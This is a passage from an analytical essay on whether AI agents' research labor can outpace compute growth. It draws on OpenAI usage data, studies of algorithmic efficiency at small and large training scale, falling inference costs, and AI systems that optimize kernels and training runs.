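OpenAI did not give the share itself, but no share can exceed 100 percent, so it was at most 1 percent in January. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would fit the statement, as would one from 0.1 to 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, if the other 90 percent counts as experiments, a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of experiments would be worth about nine times as much as the same gain in the efficiency of the agents.

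Over the same six months, token use by agents inside OpenAI grew only about 22-fold (tokens are the units of text that models read and write). This count covers all teams, and researchers increased their use faster than others. If researchers' use had grown no faster than the total, each token would have taken more than four times as much compute, and AI labor would have grown much more slowly than the chips assigned to it.

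OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measures AI labor in working time. Until June, the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median member of the research organization used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

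So agents' running time at least tripled in about two and a half months, while a chip supply that grows 3.3-fold a year expands by less than 30 percent in that time. This is the best evidence so far that AI labor can outgrow compute, but most of the rise probably came from researchers taking up a new tool and from chips moving to a use that had barely existed. That shift ends once agents have a substantial share of the chips. After that, AI labor can outgrow experiment compute only if agents need less compute to run or become more capable.

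An hour of an agent's running time is also worth less than an hour of a researcher's time. Between January and July, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more capable models add to research, measuring capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using the company's models, whose scores had risen 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated. A survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point.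 By this calculation, AI labor still depends mainly on how many chips companies assign to it, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's figures shows substitution between two kinds of labor, people and agents, and provides little evidence about substitution between labor and experiments. In the two-efficiency model, better agents receive a larger share of the chips when σ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1, so one could read the rise as evidence that σ is above 1. But that model leaves out human researchers. In 2026, agents were taking over work that people had done, so their share of the chips could rise even if neither people nor agents could replace experiments.

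OpenAI's data support the assumption that labs can quickly move chips between uses. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its new Astra model to more secure computing environments. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Similar work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. All of these chips stayed in training and experiments, so this does not show how readily a lab would move chips from agents to experiments.

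### Training efficiency at small and large scale

If research had turned toward experiments that use less compute, one might expect small training runs to have become much more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for 2012 to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same quality.

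Most of the tested improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of language model before the Transformer replaced it in 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total gain for small models stays under 100-fold even with published estimates for better data and other changes outside these tests.

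They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The more compute a run used, the larger the Transformer's advantage, from 7.9-fold at a low standard of quality to 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to about $10^{22}$ operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, the pattern gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The other improvement that grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The gains work out as follows over eleven years:

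| Scale of training | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Very small runs ($10^{16}$ operations) | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Small runs, with published estimates added | under 100-fold | at most 1.5-fold |
| Notable models of 2023 (about $10^{22}$ operations), reconstructed | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Hundreds of past language models, an earlier estimate | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |

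Cunningham and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency at frontier scale grows 2.5-fold a year. This matches the earlier estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues could only partly reproduce. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier runs, five years of progress cut the compute needed to about an eighth for small runs and about a hundredth for frontier runs.

The gains at large scale also help experiments less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of gain depends on the comparison model. A series of ever larger Transformers of the same design appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over LSTMs, because its advantage grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the series has a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. The 63 percent growth therefore does not benefit a researcher who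 tests ideas on small Transformers today.

Small experiments understate the value of changes that help at large scale, and might even make some look harmful. They can also overstate a change's value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In that case, in the notation of the frontier version, the gain $x$ from extrapolating small runs is lower than one would expect from the price of a small run.

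Cunningham and colleagues consider whether directed research produced this pattern. Labs expected their compute to keep growing, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. They also needed large amounts of compute to test such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

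One of their own figures supports this. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is as fast as the highest estimate for frontier models, which are far larger. This may be partly because programmers compete to train NanoGPT, a GPT-2-sized model, as fast as possible. People seem to have made quick progress on small training runs where they tried to. The comparison is loose, however, because GPT-2 is larger than the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, and the periods differ.

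The largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated the figures for large runs over several orders of magnitude. They did not test different data sets or training after the initial stage. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most software progress, and estimates total software progress, including this later training, at about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. If better data help small models as much as large ones, small experiments have gained more than 1.5-fold a year.

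None of this contradicts the theory, because the theory's premise did not hold between 2012 and 2023. Compute grew quickly, AI systems did almost no research, and labs had little need to economize on small experiments.

### The cost of running a model

Forethought's adjusted estimate is that the efficiency of running models doubles every six months. That is a fourfold gain a year, compared with 1.5-fold for small training runs. If both rates continued, the efficiency of AI labor relative to that of small experiments would grow by a factor of 2.7 every year.

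OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, performs as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and the price includes a profit margin that the company can change.

The faster fall in running costs does not prove that labs have put more effort into running models than into experiments. Running costs may be easier to reduce, and the commercial work of serving customers also lowers them.

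### AI systems that cut compute costs

OpenAI's documented savings come from the commercial work of serving its models. The company used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, to rewrite its kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. The rewrites and other kernel improvements from Sol reduced the total cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20 percent, so the same spending now supports 25 percent more use.

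Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. It ran hundreds of experiments on the design of the small model, supervised its training, and raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15 percent. AI labor thus used experiments to make AI labor cheaper. This was feasible partly because the draft model is small, so each experiment needs little compute.

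In an older example, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve, presented in 2025, found improvements to algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Such a saving shortens final training runs and any experiment that trains a similar model, so it helps experiments more directly than OpenAI's savings do. It is also much smaller, although an agent could find many such savings.

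Cunningham and colleagues describe a test that comes closest to measuring whether AI labor makes experiments cheaper. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a task on which human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent gain. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people do, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. They had probably used up the ideas they could find. The plateau does not show that compute was the bottleneck, because their budget covered experiments as well as inference.

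That limit may be moving. On OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, Sol scored 9.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 percent. On a test of writing kernels, the score rose from 29 to 61 percent. The NanoGPT scores are hard to interpret because the cheaper Terra scored 14.5 percent, higher than Sol.

In these cases, the measured savings are large for running models and small for training them. This fits the suggestion by Cunningham and colleagues that AI systems do best where results are easy to check, and it would leave experiments as the lagging input. But companies choose what to publish, and a lab has more reason to advertise a lower serving cost than to show its competitors a better way of running experiments.

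OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The increase could have come from experiments that need less compute, more compute for each researcher, or agents that prepare and monitor more runs. OpenAI notes that its compute has grown significantly since 2025 and that agents now do much more of the monitoring. It did not report the average compute per experiment, which would help separate these causes.
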